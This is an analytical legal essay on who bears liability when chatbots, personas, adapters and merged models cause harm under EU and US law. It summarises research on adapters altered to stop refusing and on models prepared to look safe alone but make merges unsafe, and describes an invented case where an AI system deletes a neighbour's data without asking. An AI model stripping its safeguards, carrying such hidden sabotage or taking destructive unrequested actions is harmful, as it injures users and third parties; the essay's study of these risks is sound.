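Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, built 120 merges from three open models. Some merges added a harmless mathematics adapter, and others added a version deliberately altered to stop refusing. In tests on 400 harmful requests, the mathematics adapter did not raise the failure rates of Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1, which started at 20 and 17 percent. Mistral started at 48 percent, and even the mathematics adapter raised its failure rate. Which of the four merging methods was used made little difference.

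The reassuring results for Qwen and Llama came from sending each request once. When Ma and colleagues made repeated attempts to get past refusals, the mathematics merges based on Qwen failed roughly three times as often as those based on Llama, although the two had looked equally safe in the single-request tests. Much of that weakness was already in Qwen before the merge. A platform that screens merges with a fixed list of questions could therefore approve one that fails under repeated attempts, and a developer could wrongly blame the merge for a flaw in its own model.

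In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. They had trained one to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm and the other to refuse attacks.

| Model | Graded harm correctly | Refused attacks | Answered harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
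| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged, four methods | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% | 72.9–81.0% |

The merged models still refused requests but lost their judgement in grading, where random guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time. The two sets of changes were almost unrelated in direction, so they didn't conflict, but the refusal changes were four to five times larger and overwhelmed the others. When Choudhary and colleagues trained both versions on equal amounts of data, one merging method gave nearly the opposite result, with refusals falling to 29.2 percent. These experiments covered only one small model and one pair of skills, but they show that combining two safety features doesn't always make a product safer.

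Someone can also cause the failure on purpose. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) showed, with nine models, that a person can prepare a model that behaves safely alone but makes a merged model unsafe. The injured user would then have a claim against the saboteur, but *Compress then Merge* (2026) warns that merging makes the supplier of a bad part harder to trace. Adapter authors can get some protection by building adapters that work badly once merged, as *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) describes, though a merged model that works badly is not necessarily safe.

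### How much a developer could predict

The best technical case for foreseeability is that simple combinations of traits often have the effects one would predict from each trait alone. In *PERSONA* (2026), researchers added a vector for inventiveness to one for nervousness. The model scored 87.9 on inventiveness and 44.8 on nervousness, compared with 88.4 and 45.6 when they applied each vector alone. Side effects on other traits stayed below a fifth of the main effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training could partly predict which answers would go wrong afterwards.

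Adding up the separate effects of components becomes less reliable when they interact. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models two clues about a user's identity, such as race and gender, and the combined effect on the replies was 28 to 38 percent smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that when two traits oppose each other, no weighting of the second lets a model express both fully. A cautious medic merged with a reckless daredevil seems to be such a pair. Someone could use the theorem to predict that one trait would suffer, but not which one.

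A developer could therefore have known by the end of 2023 that personas and further training can weaken safeguards, and by the end of 2024 that merges can spread unsafe behaviour. Today it could also know that emotional conversations, warm personas and weakly protected base models deserve extra tests. But it could not tell from the descriptions alone whether this combination of medic persona, model and the man's memories would approve a double dose.

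A platform with 10,000 personas has 49,995,000 possible pairs, before anyone adjusts the weights or adds an adapter, so testing every combination in advance is impossible. But users will only create a small fraction of those pairs, and a platform that hosts them can test each one when it appears by asking the merged character about pills several times and in several ways. A developer whose weights are on other people's computers cannot test each new pair, but it can run the same tests on a sample of likely personas and adapters before it publishes the weights.

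## The European Union's rules on modified software and fine-tuned models

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability directive and covers software, including AI systems. This settles by statute whether a chatbot is a product, a question American judges are still working out. The directive also contains a written test for when someone who changes a product becomes responsible for it, which New York's judges had to develop through accident cases.

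A directive requires each of the EU's 27 member states to pass a national law with the same content, a step known as transposition. Injured people then sue under that national law. States may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive unless it allows them to be.

### Software as a product, and the horseradish problem

Article 4 lists software as a product. Recital 13, one of the explanatory notes before the articles, adds that this applies whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service. The dispute in the California cases against OpenAI over whether software is a product or a service would therefore be resolved quickly in Europe. Software developers count as manufacturers, as do "providers" of AI systems as defined in the AI Act, the EU's separate safety regulation.

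Under Recital 13, information such as media files, e-books and mere source code is not a product. Judge Conway drew a similar line in *Garcia* between an app and the ideas in it. The same difficulty arises here, because the army medic's advice about pills is also information.

The platform would rely on a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper. A columnist advised readers with sore joints to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of the correct two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held, under the 1985 directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice had nothing to do with the paper as a physical object.

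The man who doubled his heart medicine could reasonably reply that a columnist wrote the newspaper's advice and the newspaper only carried it, whereas the software itself produced the medic's advice as it ran. Recital 13 refers to damage that software causes "through its execution". His reading fits the new text better, though the Court of Justice has not yet applied it to a chatbot.

The exclusion also affects people who write and share personas. A character description is text, so its author can plausibly call it information. An adapter is a file of numbers that nobody reads for its content. Because it changes what the model calculates, it looks like a "component", which covers intangible items built into a product.

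The Directive provides compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and private data. It does not cover financial loss alone. Chatbot lawsuits often begin with psychological harm.

### Which countries are ready

As first printed, the Directive applied to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while the old rules covered those placed before that date. Neither would have covered a product launched on December 9. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on May 7, changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

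Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a chatbot can later come under the new ones. Under recital 40, a product that is substantially modified by a software update or an AI system's continuous learning counts as newly supplied on the day of the change. A substantial update in 2027 could therefore bring a service launched in 2024 under the new rules, but a routine update would not.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to transpose the Directive into national law. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) recorded their progress less than four months before the deadline.

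| Position in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public movement | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

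Germany has since joined the first group. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German parliament passed the law in October and that it covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from December 9. In Austria, consultation on a draft closed on November 12, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

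A person injured in a country that misses the deadline usually cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. National judges must still interpret their existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for being late.

### Misuse that is "not unreasonable"

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is close to the American consumer-expectations test, based on what the public at large expects rather than the particular buyer. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, its intended users' needs, and any ability to keep learning after launch.

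European courts must also consider the foreseeable effect on a product of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A court could therefore ask how the developer of a model should have expected ordinary adapters to change it, a question the pump makers in *O'Neil* did not have to answer.

Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Recital 31 gives the examples of a machine operator's lapse in attention and the behaviour of children. The man who told his medic persona not to mention doctors probably falls within this, because he entered a fairly ordinary preference in a field provided for preferences. It probably does not cover someone who spends a weekend getting around a refusal while knowing exactly what the refusal is for.

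For users between those two, a judge would find little guidance in the phrase. Recital 46, which concerns obvious malfunctions, is slightly more helpful because it extends foreseeable use to what might result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Breaking a company's terms of use is often predictable and not necessarily unlawful. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its rules would therefore be weaker in Europe, unless the company could show that his conduct was unreasonable for a distressed 16-year-old.

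Warnings also protect the manufacturer less. Under recital 31, they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the warnings that defeated Wilson Hood's claim would not have decided the case in Europe. A court would consider them as part of how the manufacturer presented the saw, then ask whether the public could expect the blade to stay attached.

Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. In a case like *Raine*, the developer could not avoid liability simply by saying that no employee had chosen the persona.

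Under Article 5, a developer is liable for a surprising reply that hurts someone only if the product is defective. Read alone, the recital might seem to impose liability for any such reply, but recitals help judges interpret the articles and cannot create liability by themselves.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the rules make this easier in some cases. Once the claim looks plausible, Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, Article 10 lets the claimant succeed by showing that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under Recital 48, a claimant suing over an AI system can show that proof is difficult without explaining how the system works.

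This could spare the man with the medic the expense of rerunning his question with and without each layer. The platform, which has the model and the logs, might have to run those tests instead to rebut his claim. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) note that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which would make the presumption easier to obtain. They question whether the Directive permits this omission.

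### A maker that keeps control

The Directive starts from the moment of sale, when a product such as a lathe normally leaves its manufacturer's control, but extends the manufacturer's responsibility for as long as it keeps control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it adds a component or modifies the product, or if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply software updates. Under recital 19, that ability keeps a product within the manufacturer's control after launch, so a developer that hosts its own model will almost always have control.

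Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to an addition merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. It does consent if it presents another company's component as part of its own product. In recital 50's example, a manufacturer sells a smart television as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from a third party's website. If the app is defective, the television manufacturer is liable alongside the app's maker.

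A companion app that displays a user-made medic persona in its own gallery and runs it on its own servers is in much the same position as the television maker. A developer that publishes its model's weights, knowing that others train adapters for them, has a better argument that it only made those adapters possible.

The definition lists two forms of control with no "and" or "or" between them, so it is unclear whether one is enough. If the power to supply updates were enough for every purpose, nobody could modify a hosted model outside its developer's control. A customer who used a hosted training service to make a model reckless, and hid that purpose from the developer, would not become the model's manufacturer. A court could avoid this result by asking, for each modification, whether the developer made it or agreed to it. The power to update would still determine how long the developer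 had to keep the model safe.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot correct the copies that other people hold. In a similar case, where a product's owner fails to install a security update, Recital 51 relieves the manufacturer of liability if installation is beyond its control. Offering a corrected version might therefore protect the developer against a claim that it failed to provide one, but it would not protect against a claim that the weights were defective from the start.

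### The test for a substantial modification

Article 4(18) sends judges first to product safety law. If the relevant safety rules define a substantial modification, that definition applies. If they set no threshold, the Directive supplies a test with two parts, and a change must meet both:

1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it.
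2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

A change that the developer planned for does not meet the first part of the test for substantial modification, however dangerous it turns out to be. If the developer's risk assessment covers users who choose a blunt personality and write their own instructions, a user who does so has not substantially modified the product. The developer therefore tends to remain responsible for the personalization it offers.

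The European test takes the opposite approach to *Robinson*, where the manufacturer won even though it had foreseen the alteration. If Reed-Prentice had recorded that danger in a risk assessment, the hole in the gate would not have counted as a substantial modification under it.

The word "foreseen" gives companies an incentive to write thin risk assessments. A company with a careless two-page assessment would have foreseen almost nothing, so nearly every change by a customer could pass the first part of the test. But the company would still need a defence of its own, because nothing in the Directive releases the original manufacturer when a second one appears. A thin assessment might also breach safety law, and under Article 10 a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Judges could remove the incentive altogether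 by treating a risk as foreseen if any competent assessment would have included it.

Recital 39 describes the same test more loosely, treating a change in the product's risk profile as enough by itself. The article also requires a change in performance, purpose or type, and it prevails where the two conflict. Suppose an adapter leaves the medic's role unchanged but makes him more willing to approve large doses. That satisfies the recital, and the injured person could argue that it also satisfies the article, because a model that gives worse medical answers performs differently.

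The safety rules to which Article 4(18) refers also depend on whether a change was anticipated. Recital 39 mentions the EU's General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, under which a change is substantial only if it was not foreseen in the initial risk assessment and the hazard has changed or grown. For high-risk systems, the AI Act's test depends on whether the provider foresaw or planned the change when it first assessed the system's compliance with the Act.

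### Does a private user become a manufacturer?

Article 8(2) treats a person as a manufacturer if that person substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then "makes it available on the market or puts it into service". A company that downloads a model, trains it to give advice on medicines and sells the result would probably count as a manufacturer.

A man who does the same thing at home for himself does not meet the conditions of Article 8(2). Making a product available means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and putting it into service means using it for the first time in such an activity, and he has done neither. His case is harder, though, because Article 4(10) defines a manufacturer to include someone who makes a product "for their own use". If a court called him a manufacturer under that definition, Article 11(1)(a) would exempt him once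 he proved that he had not put the product on the market or into service.

The General Product Safety Regulation supports the same answer, since it does not count changes that consumers make for their own use as substantial. A private user who modifies a model only for personal use should therefore not be liable under the Directive. He could still be sued under national negligence law, for example by his mother if he gave her pills on the advice of a model he had trained to be reckless.

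The reference to a maker's own use matters more for organisations. A hospital that substantially modifies a model for its own pharmacists, without selling it, may well be putting it into service. Public funding would probably not exempt the hospital, because recital 26 treats products made for publicly funded services as having an economic character.

The definitions also cover products supplied free in the course of a commercial activity. An author who posts free characters to attract paying subscribers is therefore probably covered, while a hobbyist who shares an adapter once, with no connection to a business, is not.

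A website where people only download adapters may be neither a manufacturer nor a distributor. Article 8 can still make it liable if it lets consumers buy from traders, leads an average consumer to think that it supplies the adapter itself, and fails to identify a responsible business within a month of being asked. Liability for the platform in the medic case does not depend on this rule, because that platform runs the software that produces the answers.

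### Free and open-source models

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to recital 14, posting such software in an open repository does not count as making it available on the market unless the posting is itself commercial. The rules usually do not cover supply by a non-profit organisation. They do cover software that people pay for, as well as software that people get in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses that data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

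A university that releases a model under an open licence, or a hobbyist who shares an adapter, easily qualifies for the exemption. Companies that publish weights may not qualify, because Recital 14 describes software whose source code is open and whose licence lets anyone use, change and pass it on. Some developers withhold the code or data used to train the weights, and some licences forbid certain uses or exclude certain large users. A court might decide that such a model is not open-source.

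The company must also show that it released the model outside a commercial activity. If it gives away a model to attract customers to its paid hosting service, the claimant can argue that the release was a form of advertising. Recital 26 gives the similar example of products given away in a sponsoring campaign, which are covered. Januschewsky tentatively reaches a similar view about free tools on a company's website. This seems the better view, because otherwise a company could earn money from a model's popularity and leave its users to bear the injuries.

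Under recital 15, a business that builds free software into its own product is liable for that software's defects, and the non-commercial author is not. If the companion app loads a hobbyist's medic adapter, the man can sue the app's owner over a defect in the adapter, even if the owner got it free from a stranger. In the United States, the hobbyist might bear most of the fault and therefore owe most of the damages.

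### Defences, strangers and the victim's own mistakes

Several articles determine who pays once a court has found a defect.

| Article | Rule | In the medic case |
|---|---|---|
| 11(1)(c), 11(2) | A maker escapes if the defect probably arose after launch, except where it comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the maker's control | The platform cannot blame a later change to its own service |
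| 11(1)(e) | A maker escapes if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the maker had control | The platform must show that nobody could have found it, not merely that it did not know |
| 11(1)(f) | A component maker escapes if the finished product's design, or its manufacturer's instructions, caused the defect | A separate developer might blame the platform's design |
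| 11(1)(g) | A person who modified the product escapes if the defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect | An adapter's seller must separate the adapter's effect from the model's |
| 13(1) | Another person's conduct does not reduce the maker's liability | The stranger's character description earns the platform no discount |
| 13(2) | The victim's own fault may reduce or end it | The man's instruction may cost him part of his damages |
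| 15 | No contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person | The platform's terms of use do not help it |

A person who replaced a washing machine's motor could readily use the defence in Article 11(1)(g) if the door lock later failed. The defence is a poor fit for the seller of an adapter, because no part of the model's answer is clearly unaffected by the adapter. The seller's best evidence would be that the base model approves the same double dose with the adapter switched off. Even then, the claimant could argue that the adapter made the bad answer more likely.

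Article 11(1)(e) contains the development risk defence. After the experiments published in 2023, a company would struggle to argue that weakened safeguards were an undiscoverable danger. It would have a better chance with a rare failure that appeared only when a specific adapter was combined with a specific set of memories. States may withhold the defence in some circumstances, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so.

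Article 13(1) differs most from the law in many American states. Suppose the man's injury costs €100,000, and the court finds that the stranger who wrote the medic contributed most to it but that the man's own instruction justifies a 20 percent reduction. The platform owes him €80,000, regardless of any claim it has against the stranger. If he had instead passed the advice to his mother and she had been injured, he would be the third party, and she could recover the full €100,000 from the platform.

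When several businesses are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. It also lets a manufacturer agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company whose component it uses. A two-person firm selling adapters could ask a platform for such an agreement, which would not reduce the victim's compensation.

### Article 25 of the AI Act

The AI Act also transfers responsibility to people who change AI systems, but they owe their duties to regulators. A company that breaches these duties can be fined, and the money does not go to anyone the company has injured.

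Article 25 concerns high-risk systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or built into certain medical devices. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes over the provider's duties in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

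The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly stated that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. The Directive does not transfer responsibility in this way, so a developer can lose its regulatory duties for a system under Article 25 and still be liable as a manufacturer for a defect that was in it from the start.

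Most personas will not trigger Article 25, because a persona made for entertainment, such as a gruff companion, is not a high-risk system. The article could apply to a company that sold the medic as a tool for deciding doses, since software with a medical purpose can be a medical device. The change of purpose would matter even if the company had altered only a few lines of text.

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in June the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had given final approval to a package simplifying the Act. The package delayed the main rules on high-risk systems, which in practice include Article 25.

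### The one-third threshold

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlies most chatbots. These providers must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold for when someone who fine-tunes such a model also becomes a provider: the fine-tuning must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission can revise the threshold.

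The usual way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text) and by six. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters might be trained on 15 trillion tokens, and an adapter on 10 million tokens.

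| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Adapter training | 6 × 70 billion × 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Training the adapter uses about 1/1,500,000 of the original compute. To reach the threshold, its author would have to use 500,000 times as much, by training on 5 trillion tokens. Six operations per parameter is an upper estimate for an adapter, because the original weights stay fixed and the software does not have to calculate adjustments to them. Training on the examples three times would triple the total but leave it far below the threshold.

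If the person modifying a model cannot find out or estimate how much compute its developer used, the guidelines instead use a third of a fixed amount as the threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for most general-purpose models and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for the most powerful class, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Training the adapter still takes about 8,000 times less compute than the lower threshold.

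Compute is a poor measure of danger, since small adapters can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of their training. Merging is an even clearer example. Averaging two models with 70 billion weights each takes about three operations per weight, or 2.1 × 10¹¹, not counting the training that produced them. But the compute threshold determines who has to prepare documents about a model, and it would make little sense to require a copyright policy from everyone who trains one to talk like a soldier. The threshold is misleading only if a company treats it as a limit on liability for injuries.

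The developer of the 10-million-token adapter could become a manufacturer under the Directive by selling it inside a medical app, while remaining far below the AI Act's threshold for a model provider. A breach of the AI Act can still be used as evidence in a claim under the Directive. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the relevant safety requirements, and it can presume a defect if the product breached a requirement meant to prevent the injury. A breach of the copyright rules would not support that presumption in a claim by a man who took too many pills.

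The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for the proposal's return, while a leading centre-right member answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The AI Act is enforced by fines, which do not compensate injured people. To get compensation, an injured person has to use the national laws that transpose the product liability Directive, or each country's ordinary law of negligence and contract.

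## How statutes and jurors divide fault between developers, deployers and users

Under the European directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what a liable platform owes. American juries usually assign each party a percentage of the fault, and in many states a company pays only its own share. Legislators have started to write rules for dividing fault for harm involving AI, and researchers have tested how ordinary people divide it.

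### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* is a U.S. bill that would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue over them in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk still listed its status as introduced, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal use. A deployer becomes liable as if it were the developer in two situations:

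- It makes a substantial modification to the system.
- It intentionally misuses the system contrary to its intended use, and the misuse is the proximate cause of the harm.

A substantial modification is a deliberate change to a product's purpose, function, design or manner of use that the developer did not authorize or reasonably anticipate when the product left its control. Changes that only reduce a risk don't count.

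The man's instruction to his medic would not count as a substantial modification, because the service invited such instructions. An adapter that strips out refusals is harder to classify, because it changes how the model functions. But a developer that publishes its model's weights today would find it hard to deny that it anticipated such adapters. If it did anticipate them, the adapter is not a substantial modification and the developer stays responsible, much as under the European test.

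Even a substantial modification protects the developer only from strict liability, and only for harm "solely caused" by the modification. An adapter and its base model produce each answer together, so the developer would struggle to prove that the adapter alone caused the harm.

The bill treats private users more harshly than the European directive does. A man who trains an adapter at home that makes a model give reckless advice, in a way the model's developer could not have expected, would himself count as a developer, even if he never sold the adapter. If he passed the advice to his mother and she was injured, she could sue him under the bill.

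The bill's insolvency rule could be even harsher. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer "may be held liable" to the same extent as the developer would have been. Read literally, this covers the son even if he changed nothing, because he used the system. He could seek reimbursement from the developer, but a bankrupt company would probably pay him very little. The sponsors presumably meant the rule for businesses, and a court might rely on the word "may" to spare him.

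Under the bill, a court must dismiss a deployer that asks to leave the case if the developer is solvent and also a party, unless the deployer modified or misused the system. A companion app that runs another company's model as intended could therefore leave the developer to defend the case alone. Neither company could enforce terms of use that waive the injured person's rights or unreasonably limit liability.

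The bill has no rule for reducing an award when the injured person was also at fault. It displaces state law only where the two conflict, so a court might apply the state's rule.

### Federal proposals from the autumn of 2026

The later federal proposals deal mostly with other dangers. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that in September 2026 negotiators were debating a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". Harm to one confused man with a bottle of pills would not count as catastrophic in that sense, but the draft could still affect him because it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The extent of that effect would depend on whether the final wording covered ordinary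 injury law.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley called AI agents "a product" and said their makers should answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers only hacking. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator is liable under the bill if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer is liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. It makes sense to hold developers of agents liable for what they should have known, since they can test for such abilities and most users cannot.

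In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). An earlier bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, would put more responsibility on some users. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers would remain responsible for checking the AI output they rely on, and developers would have to publish their models' specifications, according to PYMNTS. This might suit a hospital pharmacist who configures a model, but the man with the medic persona lacks the professional training to check its output.

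### Colorado's rule on relative fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* includes a rule on dividing fault, but the rule applies to very few cases. The bill became law in May 2026, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and replaces a broader AI law that companies had challenged in court. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), a judge had paused enforcement of the older law because the legislature was likely to replace it, and the Federal Trade Commission thinks the new one is still too broad.

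Section 6-1-1707 requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers "based on their relative fault". It applies only to discrimination claims over important decisions about a person, such as whether to offer them a job, loan or home. It does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows, or shift liability to the claimant unless existing law already does.

Suppose a letting agency gives a chatbot the persona of a tough landlord, has it rank applicants, and ends up rejecting people because of their race. If the developer sold the model for screening tenants, a court might put 70 percent of the fault on the agency and 30 percent on the developer. If the developer never intended, advertised or configured the model for that purpose, the developer is not liable under this section.

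The law excludes an ordinary chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. The letting agency's chatbot would lose that exclusion because the agency configured it to rank applicants. The law would not cover the medic persona, because nobody used it to decide whether the man could have health care. The statute also preserves existing product liability law, so the man's claim would proceed as before.

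Colorado's rule also makes a developer's stated purpose matter more than foreseeability. Under New York law, the question in the pill case would be whether the developer should have expected the misuse. In Colorado, a developer can foresee that landlords will misuse its model and still avoid liability under section 6-1-1707 if it never designed, documented or sold the model for that use. This gives developers a good reason to describe their products narrowly.

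### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed that October, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from asserting as a defence that it "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while unions supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

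The word "modified" covers people who train adapters, and "used" would cover the man with the medic if his mother sued him. None of them could argue that nobody is responsible because the model acted on its own.

The statute leaves every other defence available. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. OpenAI can therefore blame Adam Raine in its California case, but it can't blame ChatGPT as an independent actor. A developer might also argue that a reply was unforeseeable because nobody had planned for the model to behave that way, which comes close to the banned argument that the model acted independently. A judge could reasonably admit evidence that careful testing would not have found the problem, but exclude a claim that the model made its own choice.

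AB 316 controls what defendants may argue, but it does not tell jurors what to do if they blame the machine anyway.

### Four accidents and 199 mock jurors

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, producing 398 sets of answers. In every case, the victim had lost $100,000.

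- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and shared the recordings online. A scammer used one to convince her husband that someone had kidnapped her, and he paid without calling her.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man asked an AI system for a diet for his friend and added his own advice to fast. The friend ignored the system's warning to see a doctor about kidney conditions, which he had, and the fasting put him in hospital.
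- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system for feedback. The company trained its system on the file, strangers extracted long passages, and the author lost his book deal.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website. It deleted a neighbour's business records from their shared server without asking.

The participants first learned three tests for fault: whether the person had been careless, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether anyone could have foreseen it. They then worked in three phases. In the first, they divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI system, its user and the system itself. In the second, they learned that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, so they divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned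 some of the rules for converting fault into damages and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed how much each defendant would owe.

Nguyen and colleagues wrote the cases to suggest particular divisions of fault.

| Case | Intended fault: victim / company / user | Average result in the second phase | Answers that blamed the AI in the first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | 20 / 0 / 80 | Close to intended | 15.6% |
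| Weight-loss plan | 50 / 0 / 50 | Victim 64.3% | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | 10 / 45 / 45 | Close to intended | 39.6% |
| Data loss | 50 / 25 / 25 | Victim 41.2% | 37.1% |

The weight-loss case most resembles the medic case, but its facts are much more favorable to the company because the AI system gave a safe diet and a suitable warning, while the medic approved a dangerous dose. The high share of fault assigned to the friend therefore suggests that jurors heavily blame people who ignore good warnings. It is weak evidence of how they would treat someone who relied on bad advice.

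In the first phase, 190 participants passed an attention check on both cases, and 69 of them (36 percent) gave the AI system some of the fault. One gave it 65 percent of the fault in the data-loss case because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". People who thought the AI systems they used could plan, control themselves or feel pain were at most slightly more likely to blame the system.

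### Where the machine's share went

In the first phase, three participants each assigned 10 percent of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the author, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the editor and 15 percent to the AI system. Their divisions differed once they could no longer blame the system.

| | Author | Company | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% |
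| Juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Nguyen and colleagues use two measures of what they call "blame leakage". The absolute measure compares each juror's answer with one in which the company takes the machine's whole share of the blame. Juror A gave the company that whole share, so leakage was zero. Juror B moved 8 points to the author and editor, and Juror C moved 25.

The proportional measure allows for people who scale up the remaining shares until they total 100. Dividing each share by 0.85 gives the author 11.8 percent, the company 47.1 and the editor 41.2. Juror B's answer matches those figures after rounding, so no blame leaked on this measure. Juror C still gave the author 13.2 points more than scaling would, and the editor 3.8 more. The company's share fell from 40 to 30 percent even though there was more fault to distribute.

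On the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 percent). It leaked only to the user in 31 answers, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. On the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent). This measure excludes two answers that had given the AI all the fault, leaving nothing to scale up.

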